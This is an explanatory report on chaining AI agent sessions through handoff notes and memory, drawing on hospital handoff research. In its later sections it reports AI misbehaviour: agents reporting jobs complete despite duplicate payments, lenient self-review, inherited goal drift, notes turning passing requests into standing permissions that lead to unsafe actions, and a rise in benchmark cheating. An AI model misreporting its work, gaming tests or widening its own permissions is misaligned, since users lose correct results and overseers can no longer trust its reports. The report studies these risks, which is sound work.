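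The two findings are consistent if the store separates events from current facts. A record of an event, such as "the site rejected this form", stays true, so there is no reason to delete it, but a current fact, such as "the service uses this database", is true only until somebody changes it. A log of events can therefore safely be append-only, though an agent that reads it still has to work out which facts are current.

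Models also make mistakes when updating stored facts. *StaleBench* (2026) includes a method in which a model compares each new statement with the five most similar stored facts and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The model deleted facts about people and things unrelated to the new statement. For 13% of the facts in the test, a search no longer found any version. In another case, a more capable model wrote worse memories than a smaller one. It merged separate statements into long chronologies, such as a list of every team in someone's career, and questions answered from them were right 61% of the time instead of 83%.

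Memory stores can also misrecord what people agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals as settled when the user had never accepted them. Hermes still held the old value in 27% to 47% of cases after the user had revised it. OpenJarvis kept the limits on a proposal, such as the occasions it applied to, in only 4% to 11% of cases. A colleague who had been in the conversation would be much less likely to make these mistakes.

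Anthropic has a process it calls "dreaming", in which Claude reorganises its memory and corrects errors in it. As with compaction, Claude has to judge what will matter later. Human experts make the same judgement when they write notes, but if they forget to write something down, they may still remember it when it matters.

### Who remembers on a long project

*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an eight-month research project in which Claude Code did almost all the development. In the last two months alone, the work crossed 90 session boundaries. After every compaction, the agent first read an index with one line per memory and a marker showing where to resume. Other files held the project's standing rules and a running record of each strand of work. The agent helped build this system and maintained most of it.

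For all eight months of the project, one person set the direction, made the rulings and gave every approval, and could notice when a session had misunderstood something. The case is good evidence that a chain of sessions can continue for months with a human who remembers the project. It is much weaker evidence about chains that nobody follows so closely, because this person still held some of the tacit knowledge.

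### Models that keep learning

All of these substitutes change the text around the model and keep the model fixed. The alternative is to train the model further on its own work, so that its parameters carry some of that experience into the next session. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts both approaches as continual learning for agents. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that changing the text is cheaper and takes effect immediately.

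Text alone has not yet given agents the skill that workers gain from experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It also criticises many benchmarks for testing whether agents can recall a fixed past rather than whether experience improves their later actions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* looks at text and parameters together, and suggests that further training can improve how agents use stored experience.

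No leading developer appears to have released a widely used agent that keeps updating its own parameters. One obstacle is testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, because safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of parameters. After an update, those results describe a model no longer in use. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, but leaves one step of its argument unresolved.

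If a method for absorbing memory into a model's parameters worked well, a new session would be less like a contractor and more like a maintainer returning in the morning. It would also be harder to supervise, because a person can open a memory file and delete an outdated line but can't as easily remove something from a model's parameters. If all the sessions in a chain shared and updated the same parameters, the chain would be difficult to tell apart from the single long-running agent it was supposed to replace.

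## Identical copies: shared assumptions and shared blind spots

Two doctors at a handoff trained in different places, have different habits and may differ in rank. These differences cause misunderstandings, but they also mean that one doctor may notice what the other overlooked. When the same model runs every session in a chain, the sessions have the same parameters and differ only in their context windows and in the random sampling of their output. They should therefore understand each other better than people do but be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

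### Misunderstanding and discovery between people

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed paediatric interns at the University of Chicago about the handoffs of 72 patients. They asked each departing intern to predict what the incoming intern would list as the important information, then asked the incoming interns for their lists. Departing interns failed to convey the most important item about a patient 60% of the time, although they believed they had conveyed it. The interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, yet they still rated the handoffs highly.

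Receivers picked up 65% of the things they had to do and 69% of the advice on what to expect, but only 38% of the items that were just knowledge about the patient. Chang and colleagues point to psychologists' finding that many speakers overestimate how much a listener understands.

These interns were at the same stage of training in the same hospital, so differences in background or rank probably explain little of the failure. The larger difference was that one had just spent a shift with the patient. Copies of a model differ in the same way, because only the predecessor has the work in its context window.

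Newcomers also find problems. Agarwala and Lane-Fall (2017), in *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, describe a 1982 study in which Cooper and colleagues examined more than 1,000 critical incidents in anaesthesia. Of these, 96 were associated with one anaesthetist relieving another during an operation. The newcomer discovered an error or other lapse in care in 28 of the 96, and the relief itself contributed to the problem in 10.

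That doesn't mean handoffs help nearly three times as often as they harm, because a newcomer who finds a fault has something definite to report, while people may never trace a later complication to a fact that went unmentioned. The 1982 study also concerned short reliefs, after which the first anaesthetist came back. The evidence on permanent changes is mixed.

Newcomers noticed problems such as falling blood pressure and an empty vaporizer, the device that supplies anaesthetic vapour. Any trained anaesthetist could have seen either. The newcomers may have seen them mainly because taking over a patient gave them a reason to check everything again, and a copy of a model could have that advantage too.

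### Do copies understand each other better?

A copy given the same text would interpret it much as its predecessor would. If a model tends to write "nearly done" when two tests still fail, another session of that model can probably guess what the phrase means better than a stranger could. But the successor hasn't seen the whole session. The predecessor has, so its note may leave out something that seems obvious in that context. The interns made the same mistake, and having the same parameters does nothing to prevent it.

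There is little direct evidence. In the takeover experiment by KC and Budathoki, notes written by Qwen reduced the work of a Qwen successor by 44% to 46% and that of Gemma and Devstral by 20% to 33%, while the full log helped all three about equally. Qwen may have understood its own notes best, or Gemma and Devstral may be worse at working from short notes, whoever wrote them. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Haiku's summaries hurt GPT models but not Claude Opus, but this result is also hard to interpret because Haiku is a smaller model as well as one from the same family as Opus.

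A clean test would need two models, A and B, that both write notes from the same set of logs. Both models would then continue the work from both sets of notes. The useful comparison is

**(A reads A + B reads B) − (A reads B + B reads A)**

where each term is the share of tasks solved. Each model writes once and reads once on either side of the minus sign, so a general talent for writing or reading notes cancels out, at least roughly. Anything left over is the benefit of sharing a model. KC and Budathoki did run all nine pairings of their three models, but each predecessor left its own work at its own stopping points, so the notes described different situations. No clean test of this kind seems to exist for handoff notes.

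*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a study of code and document review, gives a hint of what different models misunderstand. GPT and Gemini models looked for errors in Claude's work and raised 1,995 points that did not match a known error. Of these, 187 seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, though Song sorted them by keyword and did not check them by hand. Usually the reviewer said that a feature or tool specific to Claude did not exist. Another Claude session would presumably have been less likely to object to a real Claude feature. A successor that made the same mistake could do more damage than a reviewer, for instance by removing working code.

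### What correlated errors cost

Suppose a predecessor misses 20 of every 100 faults in its work, and a successor checking the same work would also miss 20 of 100. If their errors are independent, the successor is as likely to catch a fault the predecessor missed as any other, so it catches 16 of the 20 and 4 get past both. If the two always miss the same faults, the successor catches none of the 20.

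Error correlation, written ρ, describes where a pair falls between these cases. It is 0 when a miss by one says nothing about the other, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. If each misses a share *m* of the faults, then

**share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)**

With *m* at 20%, this gives:

| Error correlation | Faults missed by both | Predecessor's misses that the successor catches |
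|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column is the fresh-eyes check. A successor that is good at finding faults in general may still find few of the ones that matter here, because a similar worker has already missed them.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI code review and argues that a writer and a reviewer from one model family are effectively two samples of the same thing. It also argues that a reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. Two sessions of a model won't have a correlation of exactly 1, because chance affects what each one catches. People aren't independent either, since doctors who attended the same lectures can overlook the same rare disease, so the question is how much higher the correlation is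 for models than for people.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, their answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, their answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

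Using models from different companies helped only modestly. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had made them. If that trend has continued, a successor from another developer offers less variety than it used to.

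These percentages can't go straight into the formula, which uses how often both models are wrong, because Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both were wrong. The percentages do help explain why a successor might overlook a mistake if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

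Two studies from 2026 give even higher figures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. (A vote can lose to the best model simply because the other voters are weaker, so correlation need not account for the whole gap.)

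*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions and some events surprise everybody, but the gap is still large.

All three studies compare different models, and two sessions of one model presumably agree more. But the studies used quizzes and forecasts, whereas a session that inherits a half-finished program can run the code and see it fail.

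### Leniency towards one's own work

A predecessor may miss a fault that it could otherwise recognise, because it is judging its own work. According to Anthropic, agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this leniency across ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. It gave the rating either in the same conversation, where the patch appeared as its own earlier output, or in a new one, where the researchers pasted in the same patch as if a user had supplied it.

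When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it gave a working patch a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time. That rate fell to 92% in the original conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, where leniency does the most harm. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

Models are more lenient toward work that appears in the conversation as something they have just done, though the effect is much weaker if another model actually wrote it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, so knowledge of authorship does not explain the leniency.

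A human successor avoids the predecessor's attachment to the work because they are a different person. It seems that a copy can avoid it just by starting a new conversation, which is good for chains. After a context reset, the successor reads the old work in files, much as it would read a stranger's. Compaction that keeps the latest turns word for word leaves some of the work in the model's own turns, so the model may still be somewhat lenient toward that work. This is an inference, because Khullar and colleagues did not test compaction or long agent runs.

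Anthropic's experience suggests that using a separate session doesn't fully solve the problem. Its engineers had a separate agent judge the work, but it was still too lenient. It would identify a real fault, then talk itself into approving the work anyway. It also tested superficially. The engineers read its logs for judgements they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and needed several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable. They found this far easier than making the agent that wrote the code critical of its own work.

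### A clean context or a different model

A fresh session removes the old conversation but keeps the model's gaps in knowledge. A different model may not have those gaps, but it may have others. Many comparisons change the session and the model at once, so they can't show which change helped.

Song's experiments come closest to separating the two. For *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed every piece, either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh session that received only the finished work. The later study added the GPT and Gemini reviewers. Song scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that were planted errors.

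Claude scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% with the same prompt as the fresh Claude session. Neither the 1.5-point gain from a fresh session nor the further 3.5-point gain from a different model was statistically significant.

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. In the other two it scored 25.0% and 23.7%, no better than reviewing in the original session. Song corrected the claim and also dropped one run of same-session reviews after finding that most of its text appeared word for word in the script that had saved it.

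One advantage of the fresh session did hold up. When Claude reviewed its work a second time in the original session, with its first review visible, it scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session, and mostly added false alarms.

The errors that the reviewers found are more informative than their scores. Taking all the errors that at least one of two reviews found, Song calculated how many both had found. Two fresh Claude sessions had 52% in common, and a fresh session and an original one had 60%. Claude and GPT-5.4 had 46% in common, and Claude and a small Gemini model had 37%. A clean context therefore made no visible difference to which errors Claude noticed, while a different model made some. (The small Gemini model also found fewer errors, which by itself lowers the overlap.)

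In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Of the 94 it missed, a second Claude session caught 8 and GPT-5.4 caught 29. This comparison overstates GPT-5.4's advantage, because the second Claude session came from one of the weaker runs. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. In the pieces where both could be scored, they found 52% of the errors, compared with 57% for the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different from Claude.

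A different model did better on some kinds of work but not all. The fresh Claude session scored highest on code, while on tutorials all six arrangements with another model beat all four with Claude. Each group had only ten pieces, so the pattern may not replicate.

Claude planted the errors in Song's experiment on purpose, in separate sessions, so it was evidently able to think of them. A copy is probably less likely to notice mistakes that the model makes unknowingly. If so, the experiment makes copies look better at catching errors than they are.

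*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems published after their training. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to submit a final program. A model reviewing its own draft was therefore a copy of the writer with a clean context.

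| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

A copy of GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of the drafts that GPT-5.5 had got wrong, which suggests that copies do not share all their blind spots. Some of these fixes may be luck, however, because the reviewer could write a new program, and a second attempt from scratch might also have solved many of the problems. Xiang and colleagues did not test second attempts from scratch, or have the model review its own draft in the original session.

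The grid does allow the comparison proposed above for handoff notes, with reviewing in place of reading. The two same-model pairs finished with 204 correct programs out of 232, and the two mixed pairs with 200. This comparison cancels out each model's general ability, and it shows no sign that a different model makes a better reviewer. Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts, and GPT-5.5 damaged Claude's, because Claude was the stronger programmer. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, since only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong to begin with.

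These results suggest that a clean context deals with leniency, and that changing the model is worthwhile mainly when the new one is at least as capable. There is weaker evidence, including Song's overlaps, that a different model finds different errors. Evidence from outside the model, such as a failing test or a web page that doesn't load, can also help without a clean context or a different model. Anthropic's evaluator was useful partly because it clicked through the running program as a user would. A shared blind spot can still affect which tests a model runs.

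### A successor is not a reviewer

In all of these experiments, the researchers asked the model to look for faults. A successor's task is usually to finish the job, so it may not look for them. Copies in a chain without that instruction would therefore likely catch errors at lower rates than these experiments found.

The successor also learns from the handoff note what its predecessor thought. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which one session did the work, another verified it and a third directed them. The later sessions could see the earlier conclusions and merely agreed with them. A pilot from a single author's preprint is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier worry that a fuller note gives the successor a less fresh view.

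A hospital must accept this trade-off because the doctor who takes over a patient is usually the only one who will reassess the case. A developer can give the note to a successor and give a separate reviewer only the finished work and the original request. The separate review costs money and isn't always worthwhile. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, review by a copy raised the average cost of a GPT-5.5 solution from $0.19 to $0.31. For Claude, a similar review raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.39 and left the pass rate unchanged. Anthropic likewise found that its evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

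### Training both ends of the handoff

Hospitals can teach doctors to hand over better, as they did with I-PASS, but they can't replay thousands of hospital stays and adjust every doctor's habits according to how each patient fared. Developers can do something close to this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely.

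According to Salle and colleagues, Cursor includes the summaries written by its coding model, Composer, in the model's reinforcement learning. They also describe two research systems with related aims. ReSum trains a separate model to write summaries and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the agent to work from them. MemAgent trains a model to maintain a fixed-length memory while it reads a long text.

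Suppose that an attempt at a task runs through several sessions with a summary between each, and that the developer scores only the finished job. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model's parameters is then proportional to

**score of the finished job × (push towards session 1's text + push towards session 2's text + … + push towards session n's text)**

Each training update makes the model slightly more likely to write text that scored well. Scores are usually measured against an average, so a poor result makes the text less likely. The summaries are part of the text, so a summary that helped a later session succeed becomes more likely. The same update includes the later session's work, so it also changes how the model reads summaries. Training can therefore produce matching conventions for writing and reading summaries, which give copies stronger common ground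 than shared parameters alone.

But if the grader misses a fault, training rewards both the session that introduced it and the sessions that failed to notice it. A blind spot shared by the model and its grader could persist through any amount of this training.

Salle and colleagues don't describe Cursor's scoring in detail, so the consequences for short sessions have to be inferred. The case for chains assumes that no single session needs to pursue a distant objective. That assumption is fair if training scored each session on its own piece, but less safe if one score covered the whole chain. In a chain of ten 200,000-token sessions, the reward for what the model does in the first session would then depend on events nearly two million tokens later. The model would in effect be trained on one long task, even though each context window is short.

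This doesn't prove that the model has long-term aims, because it may have learned only to write clear summaries and keep its files in order. A session can still pass a plan to the next one only through text or files. Models trained on single sessions lasting many hours may also have fairly long horizons already, so the difference is one of degree. But a developer can't infer a short horizon from a short context window without also knowing how far ahead the rewards reached in training.

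Training of this kind could weaken human oversight in another way, because a score for the finished job doesn't reward summaries that people can read. Models might drift towards abbreviations that work well between copies but mean little to anyone else, although there is no evidence here that Composer has done so. A developer could guard against this by also scoring summaries for clarity, or by sometimes having a different model continue from them. Scoring each session separately would limit each reward to one session's work, but the model would then have less reason to write a good summary, because the benefit comes after the session ends.

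## Responsibility, inherited errors and inherited goals

A doctor going off duty passes on more than information. Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, reviewed about 400 articles and identified seven purposes that a handoff can serve. Most of the research treats it as a way to pass on information. But a handoff also transfers responsibility for the patient, along with the authority to make decisions, and the conversation gives the newcomer a chance to notice a mistaken assumption. (The other purposes include pointing out what is unusual about a patient and keeping up the customs of a ward.)

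### When nobody is sure who is responsible

Hospital staff don't always agree on when responsibility for a patient changes hands. *Patient handover between ambulance crew and healthcare professionals in Icelandic emergency departments* describes handovers in which no formal signal marked the change. Many of the people interviewed said it happened once the patient was in a hospital bed and a nurse had heard the crew's report. Some physicians felt responsible as soon as they heard that a patient was on the way. Others were unsure who was responsible for a patient if nobody had alerted them.

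Information can also arrive without anyone taking responsibility for acting on it. In *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, a study of two Chinese hospitals, a laboratory worker says of phoning a ward about a dangerous test result, "Calling is easy; closing the loop is hard." The person who answers may have no authority to treat the patient. A similar problem occurs when results arrive after a patient has gone home. *Emergency Physicians’ Views of Direct Notification of Laboratory and Radiology Results* found mixed views on who should tell the patient, and emergency physicians have no continuing relationship with the patient that might settle the question.

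These studies rely on what staff reported. They are good evidence that such gaps exist, but not of how often patients come to harm.

### What remains without a career

Doctors have several reasons to close these gaps. They can be blamed for mistakes. According to a figure cited in *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, up to 24% of emergency department malpractice claims stem from errors during handoffs. Colleagues also remember who leaves work undone, and the doctor may see the same patient the next day. An agent session has no licence or reputation among colleagues to lose, and it will not return to the work the next day. Any care it takes over unfinished work has to come from the model's training or its instructions.

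Losing these motives has advantages too. A doctor may play down a mistake to avoid blame, or leave a difficult patient for the next shift, but an AI session has no career to protect by doing either.

Unfinished actions remain after a session ends because they are facts about the world outside it. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says a handoff between agents must preserve the choices already accepted, the effects that have already happened, and the obligations still open. If one session promised a customer a refund, the company still owes it when the next session starts.

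The people who run the chain of sessions are accountable for its errors. The log may show which session sent a payment twice, but blaming a session that has ended achieves nothing. The operators can change the payment tool, the agent's permissions or the format of the notes, and customers can complain to them.

### A payment sent but not recorded

Suppose a session has approval to pay a supplier's invoice for £4,000. It sends the payment, but the connection times out before the bank replies. The session then ends, and its last saved note reads "Invoice approved, payment outstanding." The next session relies on the note and sends £4,000. If the first payment went through, the supplier has been paid twice.

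A crash can have the same effect. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a harness that restores a checkpoint from just before a payment that the bank has already processed. The agent's restored record doesn't include the payment, so the agent pays again.

A better note would mention the timeout, and the successor could then check the account. That still may not be enough.

| What happened to the first payment | What the successor finds if it checks at once | What it should do |
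|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank | No payment | Pay |
| It went through, but the reply got lost | A payment | Nothing |
| The bank is still processing it | No payment | Wait |

The successor can't tell the first case from the third. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot rule out a double payment unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. To guarantee that the invoice gets paid, an agent must eventually send a second request if the first never arrived. A slow request looks the same until it goes through, so if it is slow enough, the agent sends a second request then too, and the invoice is paid twice.

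Li then tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of cases. Waiting helped if delays were short and predictable. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

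The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service acts only once on each label, however many times the request arrives. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

Li's agents recovered within a single session, so they still had a record that a request had timed out. In a handoff, the first session also has to pass the key to its successor. It is safest to write the intended payment and its key to a file before sending the request. A successor that finds the entry can then resend the request with the same key, whatever happened to the first request.

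Software could instead work out the key from the details of the payment, so nobody would need to pass it on. But a company may owe a supplier two identical payments, which would then get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. They estimated that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm, and that two thirds of the harmful ones duplicated something. Matching actions by their content would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, and in 30 runs it would also have matched actions that the task required.

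People remain useful as a last resort. Where Li's services offered no way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases, and they caused fewer duplicates than where they could check and trusted what they found. But in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the job as complete, presumably because it didn't know about the duplicate. Whoever runs the chain therefore can't rely on the agents' reports and has to compare them with the bank statement.

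### When the record and the world disagree

A wrong record can cause harm whether it reports a change that is missing or fails to report one that was made. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents just after they changed a database, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the transcript. The researchers separately varied whether the transcript reported that the change had succeeded and whether the change was in the database. The table gives the share of tasks that the successors completed.

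| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Transcript reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The successors did better when the transcript was accurate. Among tasks where the change had added an entry, Sonnet 5 added it again 51% of the time when the transcript wrongly showed failure and 4% of the time when it correctly showed success. The researchers created these mismatches deliberately, so the experiment measures the damage from a mismatch but not how often mismatches occur. In their unmodified runs, all 72 changes recorded in the transcript as successful were present.

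In a second experiment, the predecessor had entered a wrong value, which stayed in place. When the researchers added a true note about the mistake with the correct value, successors got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note was irrelevant. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the predecessor appeared to have entered the correct value, successors got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. Part of the reason may be that the note showed there was work left to do, while the rewritten history suggested there was none. A handoff note that hides an unfixed mistake can be worse than one that leaves it visible.

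### Trusting the note too much

A person receiving a handoff can ask how the other person knows something, but an agent with only a note can't, and it may act on the note anyway. *MemTX* (2026) points out that what one agent writes in a shared memory can lead another to issue a refund, make a booking or send an email, and that these actions can't be undone.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models the current facts alongside an outdated note. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, ignored the note when it was plainly old, but came to follow it every time as the researchers made it look more current, for instance by giving it a newer date than the facts. This matters for handoffs because the predecessor's note is often the newest text the successor has, even when it repeats something out of date. Labelling the old text as notes removed the effect of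 the newer date. Models larger than these may be more careful, though among those tested, the bigger ones were more easily misled by dates.

Software can check some of the claims in a handoff note. Pandey, in *Handover*, describes an agent that trusted an old note and reviewed a version of a program 288 changes behind the main one. Others had already fixed most of the problems it flagged. Pandey proposes a note format that records the exact version of the code for which the note was true, plus a command that tests the note's claims. In a pilot with one trial per condition, only the agent with such a note avoided one of three planted traps, and the note made no difference on the other two. The idea is sensible but barely tested, and no command can test whether a note describes the user's wishes correctly.

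Guesses are harder to catch than outdated facts. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), chains of eight agents played text games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters. The notes filled up with guesses about what had ended a round. After eight rounds, the chains did about as well as a single agent with its full history did after four. Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to list confirmed and open points separately, changed little.

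Letting each writer reread the full record of earlier rounds helped much more. With the same 300-character limit, it recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. An agent that sees only the previous note and its own round can't tell whether an inherited guess fits the earlier evidence. For unfinished work, it is therefore better to write each note from the log than from the previous note.

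### Inherited goal drift

A successor may also inherit the goal its predecessor was pursuing. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this drift can pass from one model to another.

In their main task, a model manages the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context, tells it to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Each quarter it receives money to invest, a list of stocks and accurate growth forecasts. It also receives messages that push the other way, such as reports of polluted groundwater. The researchers measured drift after every step:

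**drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget**

Drift ranges from 0, when all of an agent's investments fit its goal, to 1, when none do. An agent whose goal is profit has a drift of 0.2 if it holds $8 million in high-profit stocks and $2 million in low-emission ones.

Under this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted. Every newer model stayed at zero drift for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were tested both with and without reasoning.

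The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, placed it in the newer models' contexts, and let each continue for ten steps. The system prompt still told them to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had kept to their goal without an earlier run in context, mostly drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to it consistently. Results varied a lot between the ten runs of most models.

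In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. Ten steps after the switch was due, a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps for both phase lengths. Gemini with reasoning was the only other model to do so for the 16-step phase, and it did not for the 32-step phase.

Most of the models that failed had recognised that the goal was now profit. They put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, so the drift score stayed high. This looks as much like a responsibility gap as a change of goal, since the successors invested the new money correctly and left their predecessor's holdings alone. In the simpler takeover, GPT-5-mini held to the goal reliably only when the system prompt stated that the budget included earlier investments.

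Drift doesn't always pass on so easily. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B inherited a notable amount of drift. This task was simpler, and there were only five runs per model. In both tasks, the drift was towards a goal many people would consider more ethical, so the models' own values may have affected the results.

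### How close this is to a real handoff

The experiment is closest to a cheap model starting a job and a stronger one taking over with the full log. It is less like a chain in which every session uses the same recent model. The newer models had not drifted under pressure, so a chain made up only of them would have had no drift to pass on in that test. (Some did drift by themselves in the version with a temporary goal.)

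The researchers also chose a predecessor run that had gone wrong and gave the successors all of it instead of a short note. A note that read "Portfolio: mostly low-emission stocks" would pass on the holdings without 30 steps of examples to imitate, so it might cause less drift, but Menon and colleagues did not test notes. The test was easier than a real handoff in one respect, because the successors could always see the correct goal. After a compaction, part of the original instruction may be missing.

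One variant used the same model throughout, but after 15 steps the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude with reasoning usually did too. Changing the instructions between sessions may therefore not be enough to redirect some models while the old history is still in the context.

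### What a reset does to the goal

A context reset would remove that history, including the pattern that the successor might continue. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models repeat fewer errors when they see fewer of their old turns. Compaction may be less effective. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked how models' manner and sense of identity shifted during long coding sessions. Over the first five compactions of one session, the shift in four Anthropic models grew about as often as it shrank. Although this shift was in persona rather than goals, the result is a reason not to assume that a summary restores the original state.

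After a reset, the next session also inherits whatever is in the note. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that writing a note can turn a passing request into a lasting goal. They had models do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model then wrote a note for later sessions.

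In those later sessions, the model needed to ask or check before making serious decisions, such as changing where a large payment would go. Without memory, the models acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Transcripts of the same chores also raised the rate, but usually by less. The transcript shows that the user was talking about an old file, while the note may contain only a general rule not to ask.

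In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here." Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to the task at hand. These notes therefore widened the agent's permissions, whereas summaries tend to lose the rules that restrict an agent.

The researchers chose later tasks to which the remembered request clearly did not apply, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary work goes wrong. The effect also varied by model. After sessions spent legitimately updating outdated tests, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%.

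Whether a reset protects the goal depends on which effect is larger. Let *d* be the chance that the current context has drifted, *s* the chance that the note passes existing drift on, and *n* the chance that the note introduces a new distortion. If a drifted session would otherwise stay drifted, then

**chance of a wrong goal after a reset = d × s + (1 − d) × n**

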